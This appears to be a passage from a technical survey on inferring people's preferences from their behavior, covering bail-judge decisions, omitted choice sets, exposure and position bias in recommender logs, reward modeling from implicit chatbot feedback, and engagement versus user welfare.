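A judge who predicts court attendance less accurately than the algorithm may be doing better at something else. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted payoff bias and checked for several goals judges might have.

Judges might care about violence even though New York law does not allow them to consider it. But at the judges' own release rate, the algorithm trained only to predict court attendance would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1%, and re-arrests for murder, rape or robbery by 13.3%. Judges might also care about racial balance in the jails. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of the people the judges jailed and 90.1% of those the algorithm would jail, but a version that matched the judges' numbers kept almost all of the gain. Finally, judges might release risky people when the jails are full, but making the algorithm release the same share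 as the judges in every three-month period hardly changed the results.

The data did not include defendants' jobs or families, so Kleinberg and colleagues relied on a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia to address these factors. Eight of 16 judges, chosen at random, received guidelines based on statistical predictions of risk, and their decisions moved towards the guidelines. The researchers argue that judges who were already pursuing their own aims well would have ignored the guidelines.

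Another possible explanation for the judges' response is that they wanted to avoid blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. This is consistent with judges worrying about blame, since a judge who follows a recommendation is less exposed if the defendant reoffends. If this explanation is right, the Philadelphia judges may have changed their decisions without learning anything about risk. The algorithm's target also leaves out the goal of avoiding blame. A learner that didn't know about the recommendations might mistake a change in judges' exposure to blame for a stronger aversion to detention.

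Few expert decisions have aims as narrow as bail decisions do. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of sentencing, where judges also weigh deterrence, retribution and remorse. Even if an algorithm predicted reoffending better than judges do, that would not show that their sentences were mistaken.

### Predicting the judge

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behavior. It used only the file, so when a judge departed from its prediction, something outside the file must have influenced the judge. If this was usually useful private information, the judges should have done better than this model.

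The judges did worse than the model that predicted their decisions. The second-most lenient judges had cut missed court dates by 9.9% with 6.6 percentage points more detention. Jailing people in the order the model expected judges to jail them would have achieved the same cut with 4.7 points, or a 13.4% cut with 6.6. Models trained on a single judge's cases also beat the real judges, so the result is not fully explained by averaging across many judges, which often improves accuracy. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the unrecorded influences, which could include a judge's mood or a defendant's appearance, mostly added noise.

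This result partly supports the assumption of noisily rational choice, but averaging out the noise would still not reveal what the judges wanted. The model of the judges achieved only about half the improvement of the algorithm that predicted risk directly, so the judges also seem to share some systematic errors. The comparison also counts only missed court dates, so a judge who releases a risky defendant because two children depend on that person would look erratic, even though the decision follows from something the judge values.

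Some judges seem to have useful private information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation and found that 90% were less accurate than the algorithm when they overruled it. Most did no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. A learner that pools all the judges would miss this difference.

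### Rambachan's test

Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, examines judges one at a time and assumes much less about them. Each judge can have different aims and private information. Rambachan tests whether any aims of a certain form, combined with any private information and accurate beliefs about what the file implies, could explain that judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making what Rambachan calls systematic prediction mistakes.

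Without further restrictions, some combination of aims and knowledge could almost always explain a judge's decisions. If every fact in the file may affect the judge's aims, the judge can have a different risk threshold for each type of defendant. Any pattern of releases then makes sense, provided that the jailed defendants of each type could have been at least as risky as the released ones. Even if only some facts may affect the judge's aims, any pattern can still be explained when the missing outcomes could be anything, because the judge might have foreseen the future perfectly and jailed only people who would have missed court.

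Rambachan therefore adds two restrictions. The first is that only certain characteristics, such as race and age, may affect how the judge weighs the two kinds of error. Everything else in the file, such as a history of missed court dates, may affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The second is an upper limit, based on the decisions of more lenient judges, on how many of the jailed defendants would have missed court.

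Suppose a strict judge jails 40 of every 100 defendants of a low-risk type, and 3 of the 60 released miss court. Lenient judges jail only 10 of every 100 similar defendants, and 5 of the 90 they release miss court. Even if all 10 they jail would also have missed court, only 15 of every 100 such defendants would miss court if all were released. The strict judge's released defendants include 3 of those 15, so at most 12 of the 40 the strict judge jailed, or 30%, would have missed court.

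The test follows from the idea of a threshold. A judge who releases only people below a threshold τ can't have a released group with an average risk above τ. A judge who jails only people above τ can't have a jailed group with an average risk below it. So among people who are alike in the characteristics that may affect the judge's aims,

$$\text{highest failure rate in any released group} \;\le\; \tau \;\le\; \text{lowest upper limit for any jailed group}$$

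If the strict judge also releases a higher-risk type of defendant, 45% of whom miss court, then the threshold τ would have to be at least 45% and at most 30%. That is impossible, so no private information could justify the judge's decisions. The judge could have done better by jailing more of the higher-risk defendants and fewer of the lower-risk ones.

Rambachan applied the test to the 25 New York judges with the most cases, who had heard 243,118 in total. The files contained so many combinations of characteristics that each combination had only about four cases on average. Rambachan therefore sorted defendants into ten groups by the risk predicted from other judges' cases.

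| Characteristics that may affect the judge's aims | Judges who fail the test | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

The correction keeps the chance of wrongly failing even one judge at 5%. Rambachan's main result, that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes, comes from the lowest figure in the last column, five judges out of 25. The true share could be higher because a judge who passes may still be making mistakes that some unusual combination of aims and private information could explain.

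The failing judges seem to underreact to risk. Where the estimates are informative, these judges act as if the safest and riskiest tenths of defendants were more alike than they are. For example, if the true risks of missing court in two groups are 80% and 20%, the odds are 16 times as high in the first group. A judge who believes the risks are 67% and 33% acts as if the odds were only four times as high. All the largest errors involved defendants near either end of the risk distribution, and most involved Black defendants.

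### What the test reveals about preferences

When a judge passes, the test also gives a range for the judge's threshold. If at most 25% of any released group misses court, and the lowest upper limit for a jailed group is 40%, the threshold lies between 25% and 40%, which means the judge regards an unnecessary detention as between one third and two thirds as bad as a missed court date. When a judge fails, the range is empty, and no preferences of the assumed form fit the decisions.

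Researchers have to assume which characteristics can affect the judge's aims, because the data can't confirm it. Rambachan suggests basing this assumption on earlier research or the law, or reporting results under several choices, as the table does. A judge who jails people with long records because they seem to deserve it could fail the test while estimating every risk correctly. Failure therefore means that either the judge's beliefs or the assumptions about the judge's aims are wrong. Researchers often overlook inaccurate beliefs. In *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (2019), Bohren, Haggag and colleagues found that fewer than 7% of the economics papers on discrimination they reviewed considered them. The test also assumes that the judge cares about a particular outcome, although Rambachan found similar results when re-arrest counted as well as failure to appear.

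Rambachan's simulations suggest how much a learner could lose by treating all of a judge's odd decisions as mistakes. They compare worst-case results across everything the jailed defendants might have done if released. An algorithm that replaced the failing judges only at the two ends of the risk distribution did at least as well as the judges for every weighting of the two kinds of error, and up to 20% better for some. Replacing these judges in every case made results up to 25% worse for some weightings. This is probably because judges have useful private information about defendants in the middle of the distribution, and their aims there are close to the ones the simulation assumed.

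### Finding the better-informed expert

An observer could compare a decision maker with an adviser whose recommendations are on record, rather than comparing judges with each other. Babichenko (2026), in *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, asks whether the observer could work out which of them knows more. The main example is a government and its opposition. The public sees the results of what the government does but never the results of what the opposition proposed. One of the two knows everything the other knows and more, and the observer doesn't know which.

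If a decision maker and an adviser each choose what they think best, it may be impossible to tell from the record which of them knows more. In Babichenko's example, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3. A third of the time both choose the risky option, and it pays 3 in 80% of those cases. A third of the time both choose the safe option. In the remaining third, the decision maker takes the safe option while the adviser recommends the risky one. If the adviser knows more, the risky option would have paid 3 in 80% of these disagreements, and the adviser was right. If the decision maker knows more, it would have paid 3 in only 40% of them, and the decision maker was right. Both possibilities produce the same record, because nobody sees what the risky option would have paid when the safe one is taken.

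The observer can do better when both parties care only about winning the comparison. Babichenko studies scoring tests, which score each round and pick the winner by average score. If the two parties choose at the same time, one such test always finds the better-informed party in the long run. With two options, the decision maker gains points equal to the payoff when the choices match and loses that many when they differ. To avoid being exploited, the decision maker has to vary the choices in proportions that depend on each option's expected payoff, and a better-informed adviser can exploit any error in those proportions.

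This test leads to bad decisions. Suppose everyone knows that one option yields 100 and the other yields 1. To do well on the test, the decision maker takes the better option only once in 101 rounds. Babichenko proved that with two options, no scoring test that finds the better-informed party can guarantee more than half the payoff of good decisions, no better than tossing a coin guarantees. A more complicated test can nearly avoid this loss by comparing the two parties only in increasingly rare rounds and rewarding good results in the others.

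If one party moves after seeing the other's choice, no scoring test works in general. A test can work when one option is safe, the other is risky and the adviser speaks first, because a better-informed decision maker can then take the risky option whenever the advice is wrong, and the result exposes the error. If the decision maker moves first and wrongly plays safe, the adviser cannot prove the mistake.

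Public forecasts remove much of the difficulty. Babichenko suggests asking both parties to predict the result of the option the decision maker actually takes, then choosing the party whose predictions have the smaller average squared error. The observer can check these predictions because that result becomes known, and an honest estimate gives the smallest expected error. The model assumes that everyone agrees on how good each result is, so the observer can tell from the forecasts who knows more, but the model does not cover differences in aims.

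Forecasts would help a value learner too, because they separate what an expert believed from what the expert wanted. Kleinberg and colleagues note that if they had been able to see the judges' own estimates of risk, it would have been trivial to tell a mistaken prediction from a high threshold. Court records contain only the decision. Even if they included the estimates, nobody could check those for defendants who stayed in jail.

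## Options people did not have or did not notice

A choice is evidence about a person's values only in relation to the options they rejected. Someone who takes the last free seat on a train reveals nothing about where they like to sit. A person's choice set is the options they could have taken and were aware of. This set is known for bail judges, but most records list only what a person chose, so the learner has to assume what the other options were.

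*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a supermarket that sells two packs of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheaper, looks dull and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A learner that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

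In the formula for noisily rational choice, the mistake is in the denominator. With β = 1, the probability of buying the flashy pack is

$$\frac{e^{r(\text{flashy})}}{e^{r(\text{flashy})}} = 1 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{e^{r(\text{flashy})}}{e^{r(\text{flashy})} + e^{r(\text{plain})}}$$

depending on whether the choice set holds one pack or two. Suppose the learner starts out undecided about whether the shopper values the flashy pack one unit more than the plain one or one unit less. If it assumes two packs, the purchase has a probability of 73% under the first hypothesis and 27% under the second. The learner is then 73% sure after one purchase that the shopper prefers the flashy pack, and 99.3% sure after five. If it knew that the shopper saw only one pack, it would stay at 50% however many purchases it observed.

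People lack options for many reasons that don't appear in records of their behavior. A platform may never show them an item, and someone who uses a social network because their friends do cannot choose a world in which nobody uses it.

Even a complete list of options can mislead the learner if, as with the experts and novices, the options people face depend on who they are. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) illustrates this with cat people and dog people choosing between a cat and a dog, sometimes with a fish as a third option. Suppose cat people pick the cat 80% of the time, dog people pick it 20% of the time, and nobody ever picks the fish. If three quarters of the people not offered the fish are cat people, the cat's share in that group is 65%. If three quarters of the people offered the fish are dog people, the cat's share in that group is 35%. Adding the fish therefore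 appears to make people less likely to pick the cat, although it changed nobody's choice. The paper found evidence of such confounding in two datasets on travel choices.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues sort the learner's errors by how the set of options it assumes differs from the person's real set, and by whether the person had access to the best option across both sets. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, because that choice would show that the learner's assumptions were wrong.

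| Class | Learner's assumed set | Did the person have the best option? | Learner's typical confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits some real options | Yes | Too high | 0.040 |
| A2 | Has all the real options and some extra ones | Yes | Too low | −0.040 |
| A3 | Omits some real options and has some extra ones | Yes | Too high | −0.001 |
| B2 | Has all the real options and some extra ones | No | Too low | 0.228 |
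| B3 | Omits some real options and has some extra ones | No | Varies | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because a learner that adds no options can't have added the best one. The peanuts belong in B2 if the shopper would have preferred the plain pack.

The figures come from simulations on four grids of 20 by 20 squares, where the reward depended on reaching a goal, crossing lava and the number of steps taken. Freedman and colleagues generated six random pairs of choice sets per class on each grid, or 24 cases per class. A simulated person took the best route in their own set. The learner inferred the reward twice, once from the person's real set and once from the wrong one. Regret is how much true reward the learner loses by acting on the inference from the wrong set instead of the one from the real set. It can be negative, because a single route leaves even a correctly informed learner uncertain,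 and the wrong set sometimes leads to better behavior by luck.

The median regret was zero in every class, so the typical error did not change what the learner did. Average regret in the first four classes was also small compared with the spread between cases. But B3's worst case had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for B2 and 1.2 for A3.

B3 is so harmful because the person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set. In one example, the person has two bad routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The learner omits the rejected route and compares the chosen route only with shorter ones that cross less lava. It infers that the person likes long routes and lava, the opposite of the truth. The choice can't be the worst option in A3, where it is the best option overall. It also can't be the worst in B2 if the person had at least two options, since the learner's set then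 includes something worse.

Freedman and colleagues also tested a bias that real people might have. People may take "goal" to mean the place where a route must end, but the learner treated the goal as one feature among several. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so picked a long one that crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. This false assumption led to a regret of 0.666.

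A theorem explains why the averages for A1 and A2 cancel exactly. Suppose a person would make the same choice from set *X* as from set *Y*, and let R(X) be the true reward a learner earns if it interprets that choice using *X*. Regret is R(X) − R(Y) if *X* is the real set and *Y* the assumed one, and R(Y) − R(X) if the sets are swapped, so average regret is zero when the two cases are equally likely. The peanut example doesn't meet the first condition, because a shopper who saw both packs might have bought the other one. Real errors probably don't meet the condition that both cases are equally likely, because a learner that assumes people see everything on the shelf will err mostly in one direction.

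### Assuming fewer options on purpose

Freedman and colleagues suggest that learners should err towards assuming too many options, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a user who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee by steering it with a joystick. The user wants to keep the cup upright but can't control the arm well enough, and spills at least 75% of the coffee every time.

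Suppose the learner is undecided about whether the user wants to spill as little or as much coffee as possible, with β = 5 and rewards spanning one unit. If it assumes the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, a 75% spill makes it 92% sure that the user wants to spill. If it assumes that only 75% and 100% were possible, the same spill makes it 78% sure that the user wants to keep the coffee in the cup.

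Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this result for people who always choose their best option. If the learner's set of options contains only ones the person had, the person rejected every alternative in it, so the demonstration cannot rule out their true reward function. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration, and the learner learns nothing. If the set includes options the person lacked, the learner can become certain of a wrong reward function.

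They also prove that overestimating the choice set makes a learner overconfident, whereas the simulated learners of Freedman and colleagues were typically underconfident in that situation. The results probably differ because the proof assumes that people always choose the best option, so an extra option can only rule out reward functions. When choice is noisy, an extra option makes the demonstration less probable under every reward function, and the learner's confidence depends on how much that reduction varies between them.

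The advice conflicts partly because Freedman and colleagues look at averages, while Jonnavittula and Losey look at the worst case. It also matters whether people usually have the best option. A learner that assumes too few options is in A1, and one that assumes too many is in A2 if the person had the best option and in B2 if not. In the table, assuming too few options is therefore slightly worse than assuming too many when people had the best option and slightly better when they lacked it, though the differences are too small to be reliable. People usually lack the best option when they teach a robot with a joystick.

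A learner can't rely on demonstrations to reveal a person's choice set, because people who are trying to teach seldom demonstrate bad options. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a user can tilt a cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method instead generates alternatives from each demonstration by adding small random errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the joystick steadier. It assumes that anyone who gave the demonstration could have produced these simpler versions.

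Ten students tested the method on three tasks with a real robot arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The method estimated their goals more accurately than either a learner that assumed they could demonstrate anything or one that considered only random errors. The students also preferred the resulting behavior. But the researchers had designed each task so that users couldn't show what they wanted, which favors a method that assumes such limits. The same method might "correct" a skilled user who tilted a cup on purpose. It also needs tuning, possibly for each new environment.

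In a later paper from the same laboratory, *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) found a similar trade-off when they trained robots to copy people's actions without inferring a reward function. Their method treats each recorded action as a rough version of what the person meant to do, and looks for a simple pattern among nearby actions. Trained on demonstrations from 20 people, a robot arm played air hockey better with this method than with existing copying methods. In simulations, however, allowing too wide a range of nearby actions made the robot miss details of the task and could make it perform worse than plain copying.

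### Forbidden or merely disliked

Other recent work tries to infer the missing options from behavior. If people with different goals all avoid the same place, it may be off limits. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, tested this idea on small grids with two simulated groups of travelers, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks. Neither group could cross water. The learner received 20 routes, unlabeled by group. It sorted them by apparent preference, estimated a reward function for each group, and marked an unvisited square as forbidden if doing so made the observed routes sufficiently more probable. Forbidding a square raises those probabilities because it rules out every route through that square, and the remaining routes then share all the probability.

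Over 50 random datasets, the learner found 95.5% of the forbidden squares on average, and 86.9% of the squares it marked really were forbidden. A version that assumed a single group scored 93.5% and 85.7%, so separating the groups helped only a little. The false alarms included squares that neither group had any reason to visit. If the threshold is too low, the method can also mistake squares that people merely dislike for forbidden ones.

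More varied evidence can help. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026), a learner inferred a robot's limitations from its past work with a partner. With two mobile arms, the error fell from 19.0% after one demonstration to 0.9% after eight. Including the partner's behavior roughly halved the error with fixed arms. People are harder to study this way because their goals are usually unknown too. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) points out that methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations typically assume the learner already knows the task's reward.

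### Which products shoppers consider

Assuming that people saw options they did not see can distort estimates of their preferences. In an experiment reported in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021), 149 Yale students each made 50 choices from random subsets of ten products at random prices. More expensive products were more likely to appear on the screen. An analysis that assumed the students always saw all ten products gave a price coefficient of −0.054, while one that used the subsets they actually saw gave −0.173. A more negative coefficient means a stronger dislike of high prices, so the first analysis missed more than two thirds of the students' dislike.

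Abaluck and Adams-Prassl recovered most of the missing effect without using the subsets. Under common assumptions, if shoppers consider every product, raising the price of product A by one dollar changes demand for B as much as raising the price of B by one dollar changes demand for A. If prices also affect which products people notice, the two effects can differ, and researchers can infer from the size of the difference how attention responds to price. Two versions of this method gave price coefficients of −0.157 and −0.196.

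They then applied the method to Medicare Part D, which provides drug insurance to older Americans. About 94% of the people in their sample kept the previous year's plan. If everyone had compared all the plans, this would imply that people found switching as unpleasant as losing $1,224. But people responded much more strongly to changes in their own plan's premium than to changes in other plans' premiums, which suggests that many weren't looking at the other plans. Allowing for this inattention cut the estimate to $287 and implied that people considered about two plans on average. With the lower estimate, automatically moving people to a cheaper plan would produce large benefits if limited to those who would save at least $300.

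Limited choice sets seem to be common in insurance. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan et al., 2021) found that more than three in four households chose a car insurance deductible that its model could explain only if they had considered a limited set of options.

Some economists also assume fewer options on purpose. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) explain in *A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* that including options a person did not have or notice biases the standard model, but using a suitable subset of the real options need not. One way to build a subset is from past purchases, since shoppers must have known about products they bought. In a study of chocolate bars, a typical increase in advertising seemed to raise a bar's value by 90% of the average price when the researchers assumed that shoppers considered every bar, but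 by 45% when they used only the bars each shopper had bought in the past year.

These figures come from Crawford and colleagues' 2022 correction, published after they found that their original subsets could still cause bias. Suppose a shopper buys bar 1 and then bar 2. The original method compared this sequence with all other sequences of the two bars, including bar 1 twice. But a shopper who bought bar 1 twice would have given the researchers no reason to include bar 2, so the set of options depended on the choices being explained. The corrected method compares the shopper's sequence only with those that would have produced the same set. Jonnavittula and Losey's alternatives also depend on the demonstration, so their method may have a similar bias.

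Bhattacharya and Martin (2026), in *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare*, prove that purchases alone often can't show whether shoppers ignored a product or disliked it. If each shopper ignores a fixed set of products, the same purchases at every price could also come from shoppers who consider everything but rank the ignored products below all the others, whose order stays the same. Unequal responses to prices don't settle the question either, because they can also arise among fully attentive shoppers whose choices depend on their income.

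Bhattacharya and Martin show that, despite this ambiguity, economists can still calculate how much money would compensate people for a price change, as long as the change doesn't affect which products they consider. But an assistant deciding whether to point out the plain peanuts needs to know whether the shopper overlooked them or disliked them. A discount could reveal this if it were large enough to make the plain pack the first choice of everyone who considered it, because anyone who still didn't buy it must have overlooked it.

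## What clicks, copies and watch time leave out

An engagement log rarely shows whether people disliked or overlooked what they did not choose. An item that a user didn't click may never have appeared on the screen, or the user may have stopped scrolling before reaching it. The user may also have liked it without doing anything the log records. Clicks are ambiguous too, because people click impulsively on things they would rather not see. Each of these problems needs its own remedy.

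### What appeared on the screen

Twitter (now X) users write around 400 million posts a day, and each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system decides which ones they see by removing illegal material, selecting some candidates and ranking them. The log therefore contains no reaction for nearly every pair of user and post, because the user never saw the post. A learner that treats these blanks as a lack of interest suffers from exposure bias, and underrates whatever the system has tended not to show. The error can sustain itself if the system uses the same estimates to decide what to show next.

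*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) also describes how people click the top search results more often, even when a lower one would answer their question better, because they may stop at the first result that seems good enough. Researchers measured this position bias by tracking people's eye movements, and ranking algorithms improved once they corrected for it.

A standard correction is inverse propensity weighting, which counts each click as one divided by the probability that a user sees the item (the propensity). Suppose a news site has two slots, and readers notice the top one 80% of the time and the bottom one 20% of the time. Among readers who notice the articles, 30% click article A and 50% click article B. The site has shown each article 1,000 times, but mostly in different slots.

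| | Shown at the top | Shown at the bottom | Clicks | Click rate | Rate after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article A | 900 | 100 | 222 | 22.2% | 30% |
| Article B | 100 | 900 | 130 | 13.0% | 50% |

A gets 216 clicks at the top and 6 at the bottom, while B gets 40 and 90. A therefore looks more popular in the log. To correct this, the site counts each click at the top as 1/0.8 = 1.25 clicks and each click at the bottom as 1/0.2 = 5. A's total becomes 300 and B's becomes 500, which gives the true rates. In general, the estimate for an article is

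$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\text{click}_i}{p_i}$$

where *n* is the number of times the site showed the article and *pᵢ* is the chance that the reader noticed it on occasion *i*. If readers notice an article with probability *p* and then click it with probability *r*, they click on a fraction *pr* of all occasions, so dividing by *p* leaves *r*.

The correction works only if the propensities are accurate. If the site wrongly assumed that readers notice the bottom slot 40% of the time, it would estimate 28.5% for A and 27.5% for B, and A would lead again. Small propensities also make the estimates noisy. In a slot that readers notice 1% of the time, each click counts as 100, so a few clicks can decide the result. Weighting also can't produce an estimate for an article that nobody has seen, which is the overlap problem again.

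The site could try to estimate the propensities from its own log. Readers click A 24% of the time at the top and 6% at the bottom, which suggests that they notice the top slot four times as often, provided that similar readers saw A in both slots. A personalized feed violates this condition because it puts an article at the top for readers who seem likely to click it. Their interest is then a confounder, like a user's unrecorded goal. Swapping the slots at random for a small share of readers would remove this problem.

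A chatbot usually shows one answer at a time, so position matters less. But its log contains no reactions to the answers it did not give.

### Liking an answer and acting on it

The news site could treat a reader who noticed an article and didn't click as uninterested. That is less reasonable for a chatbot user who reads an answer and doesn't copy it, since many people read a useful answer and move on. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* presents a method for this case, called ImplicitRM. A copy occurs only if the user likes the answer and also acts on it, so every answer belongs to one of four groups:

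| | User acts on what they like | User does not act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copy | No copy |
| Dislikes the answer | No copy | No copy |

The log identifies only the group in the top left. The other three look the same.

ImplicitRM trains two small networks on top of a language model that stays fixed. For each prompt and answer, one network estimates the probability *y* that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates the probability *t* that the user acts. If there is no copy, the chance that the user liked the answer anyway is

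$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{y(1-t)}{1-yt}$$

In the earlier example of the code snippet and the piece of advice (*y* = 0.6 for both, *t* = 0.5 and 0.1), an uncopied snippet still has a 43% chance of being welcome, and uncopied advice has a 57% chance. So the lack of a copy is clear evidence that the snippet was unwelcome, but very weak evidence that the advice was. The liking network then trains on each uncopied snippet as 43% liked and 57% disliked, instead of fully disliked. The acting network trains on similar fractions, and the method recalculates both sets after each small update.

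The researchers, several of whom work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, tested the method on three public datasets of rated answers. They split the ratings at the median into "liked" and "disliked", simulated which answers users would copy, and trained reward models on the copies alone. They compared the models' predictions with the true labels, mainly using R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for.

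| Dataset | Silence treated as dislike | Plain inverse propensity weighting | Best earlier method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer (helpfulness) | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.279 | 0.311 |
| UltraFeedback (overall quality) | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.475 | 0.521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) | 0.554 | 0.591 | 0.754 | 0.787 |

Plain inverse propensity weighting helps little, and worsens results on HelpSteer, because it still counts an uncopied answer as disliked. The best earlier method on each dataset allows for the possibility that some uncopied answers were liked, and it achieves more than four fifths of ImplicitRM's gain. Most of the gain therefore comes from no longer treating the lack of a copy as dislike.

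A larger language model reduces the error but doesn't remove it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, treating silence as dislike gave an R² of 0.479 with an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.613 with a 32-billion-parameter one. ImplicitRM scored 0.755 and 0.806 with the same models, so the small model with the correction did better than the large one without it. The amount of silence matters more than the size of the model. On UltraFeedback, the gap between the two approaches was about 0.65 when users copied only a tenth of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 when they copied nine tenths.

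The difference also affected chatbot behavior. The researchers used the reward models to train a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, and another language model judged whether its replies to harmful requests were safe. On one benchmark, the judge rated 77% of replies safe after training with the uncorrected reward model and 88% after training with ImplicitRM's.

### Whether copies can separate the two

The paper describes its training objective as theoretically unbiased. The theorem behind this claim is that if the estimated probabilities of the four groups are correct, the objective equals, on average, the one a developer would use if everyone's opinion were known. But the method calculates those probabilities from its own estimate of how much people like each answer, which is what it is trying to learn. The theorem doesn't show that a learner starting from wrong estimates will reach the right ones.

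A copy rate gives only the probability that a user likes an answer multiplied by the probability that a user who likes it copies it. A copy rate of 30% could mean that 60% of users like the snippet and half of them copy it, or that 30% like it and all of them copy it. Any two estimates that multiply to 30% fit the log equally well, and once ImplicitRM reaches such a pair, its updates no longer change the estimates. If a learner could set both probabilities separately for every answer and started with the same guess for both, it would estimate each as the square root of the answer's copy rate. It would conclude that 55% of users like the snippet and 24% like the advice, although the true figure for both is 60%.

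A real network can't set each probability separately, because it has to fit patterns that hold across many answers. This can help separate liking from acting if they depend on different features of the text and the developer builds that difference into the networks. But ImplicitRM's two networks have the same design and receive the same input. The formulas also stay the same if the networks swap roles, so the copies don't determine which network represents liking.

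The experiments don't settle the matter either, because the researchers simulated the feedback. The derivation assumes that, for a given text, whether people act is unrelated to whether they like it. But the simulated users always acted on answers they liked and acted half the time on answers they disliked. Every liked answer would therefore have produced a copy, so the researchers masked some copies at random to represent users who like an answer but don't copy it. If the masking ignored the text, as the description suggests, a liked snippet and a liked piece of advice were equally likely to produce a copy, and the test left out the difference that motivates the method.

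ImplicitRM also takes every copy as a sign of approval. The paper acknowledges that some clicks are accidental and leaves them to future work.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Even if a log recorded everything people saw and every reaction they had, what they did could still differ from what they wanted to do. *The Inversion Problem* gives the example of an imaginary "smart pantry" that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos, so they used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly and orders larger ones, so the owner eats far more Doritos than they want to.

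The paper calls this an inversion problem. The algorithm predicts behavior, but its designer hopes to learn a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgment. More data of the same kind will improve only the prediction. The paper compares the task to sonar, where a submarine commander needs a physical model of how sound travels through water to interpret echo times. Inferring mental states from behavior likewise requires a psychological model of how those states produce behavior. Few psychological theories are precise enough for this, since most predict the direction of an effect but not its size.

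*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) offers one such model, in which a user with two selves looks at a stream of posts or videos. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. For each item, the user also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. With probability *p*, an item triggers the impulsive self, which goes to the next item without considering whether to leave.

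A session then has two parts. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v − W* per item, for 1/(1−*q*) items on average. After that the user gains nothing more, but keeps going until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another *p*/(1−*p*) items on average, each at a cost of *W*. The expected number of items *T* and the expected value to the user *S* are therefore

$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

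The reflective self also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if *S* would be negative. With *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, the formulas give:

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

A platform can double the average session to ten items by making its content interesting for longer or by making it harder for the user to stop. The user gains 10 units of value in the first case and none in the second, but the average session length is the same. If stopping becomes any harder than this, the user quits the platform, so a platform that gradually made stopping harder would see sessions lengthen until the user suddenly left.

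Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that if only *p* changes, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with no value, because sessions lengthen for as long as the user is still willing to visit. The platform in their model is trying to make users happy, not to exploit them, but it mistakes long sessions for a sign of success.

Tempting content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. If *v* equals 2 + *p* in the example above, the user gets the most value, 6.5, when *p* is about 0.55 and sessions last 6.2 items. But sessions are longest, at 14.5 items, when *p* is about 0.90, and the value is then zero again.

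More generally, when the most engaging content is not the best for users, it must be harder to stop than the best content or must hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. The paper's example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos that does the job of one short video. The latter can happen even if the user has perfect self-control. But if no content is very hard to stop and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare. Whether a learner can trust watch time therefore depends on the kind of content, which the learner can't determine from watch time alone.

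Asking users how much they wanted to see could help. In the example with ten items and no value, they would say five. The platform could also ask users after each session how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with session length and then starts to fall, then under the model the content is valuable but users find it hard to stop.

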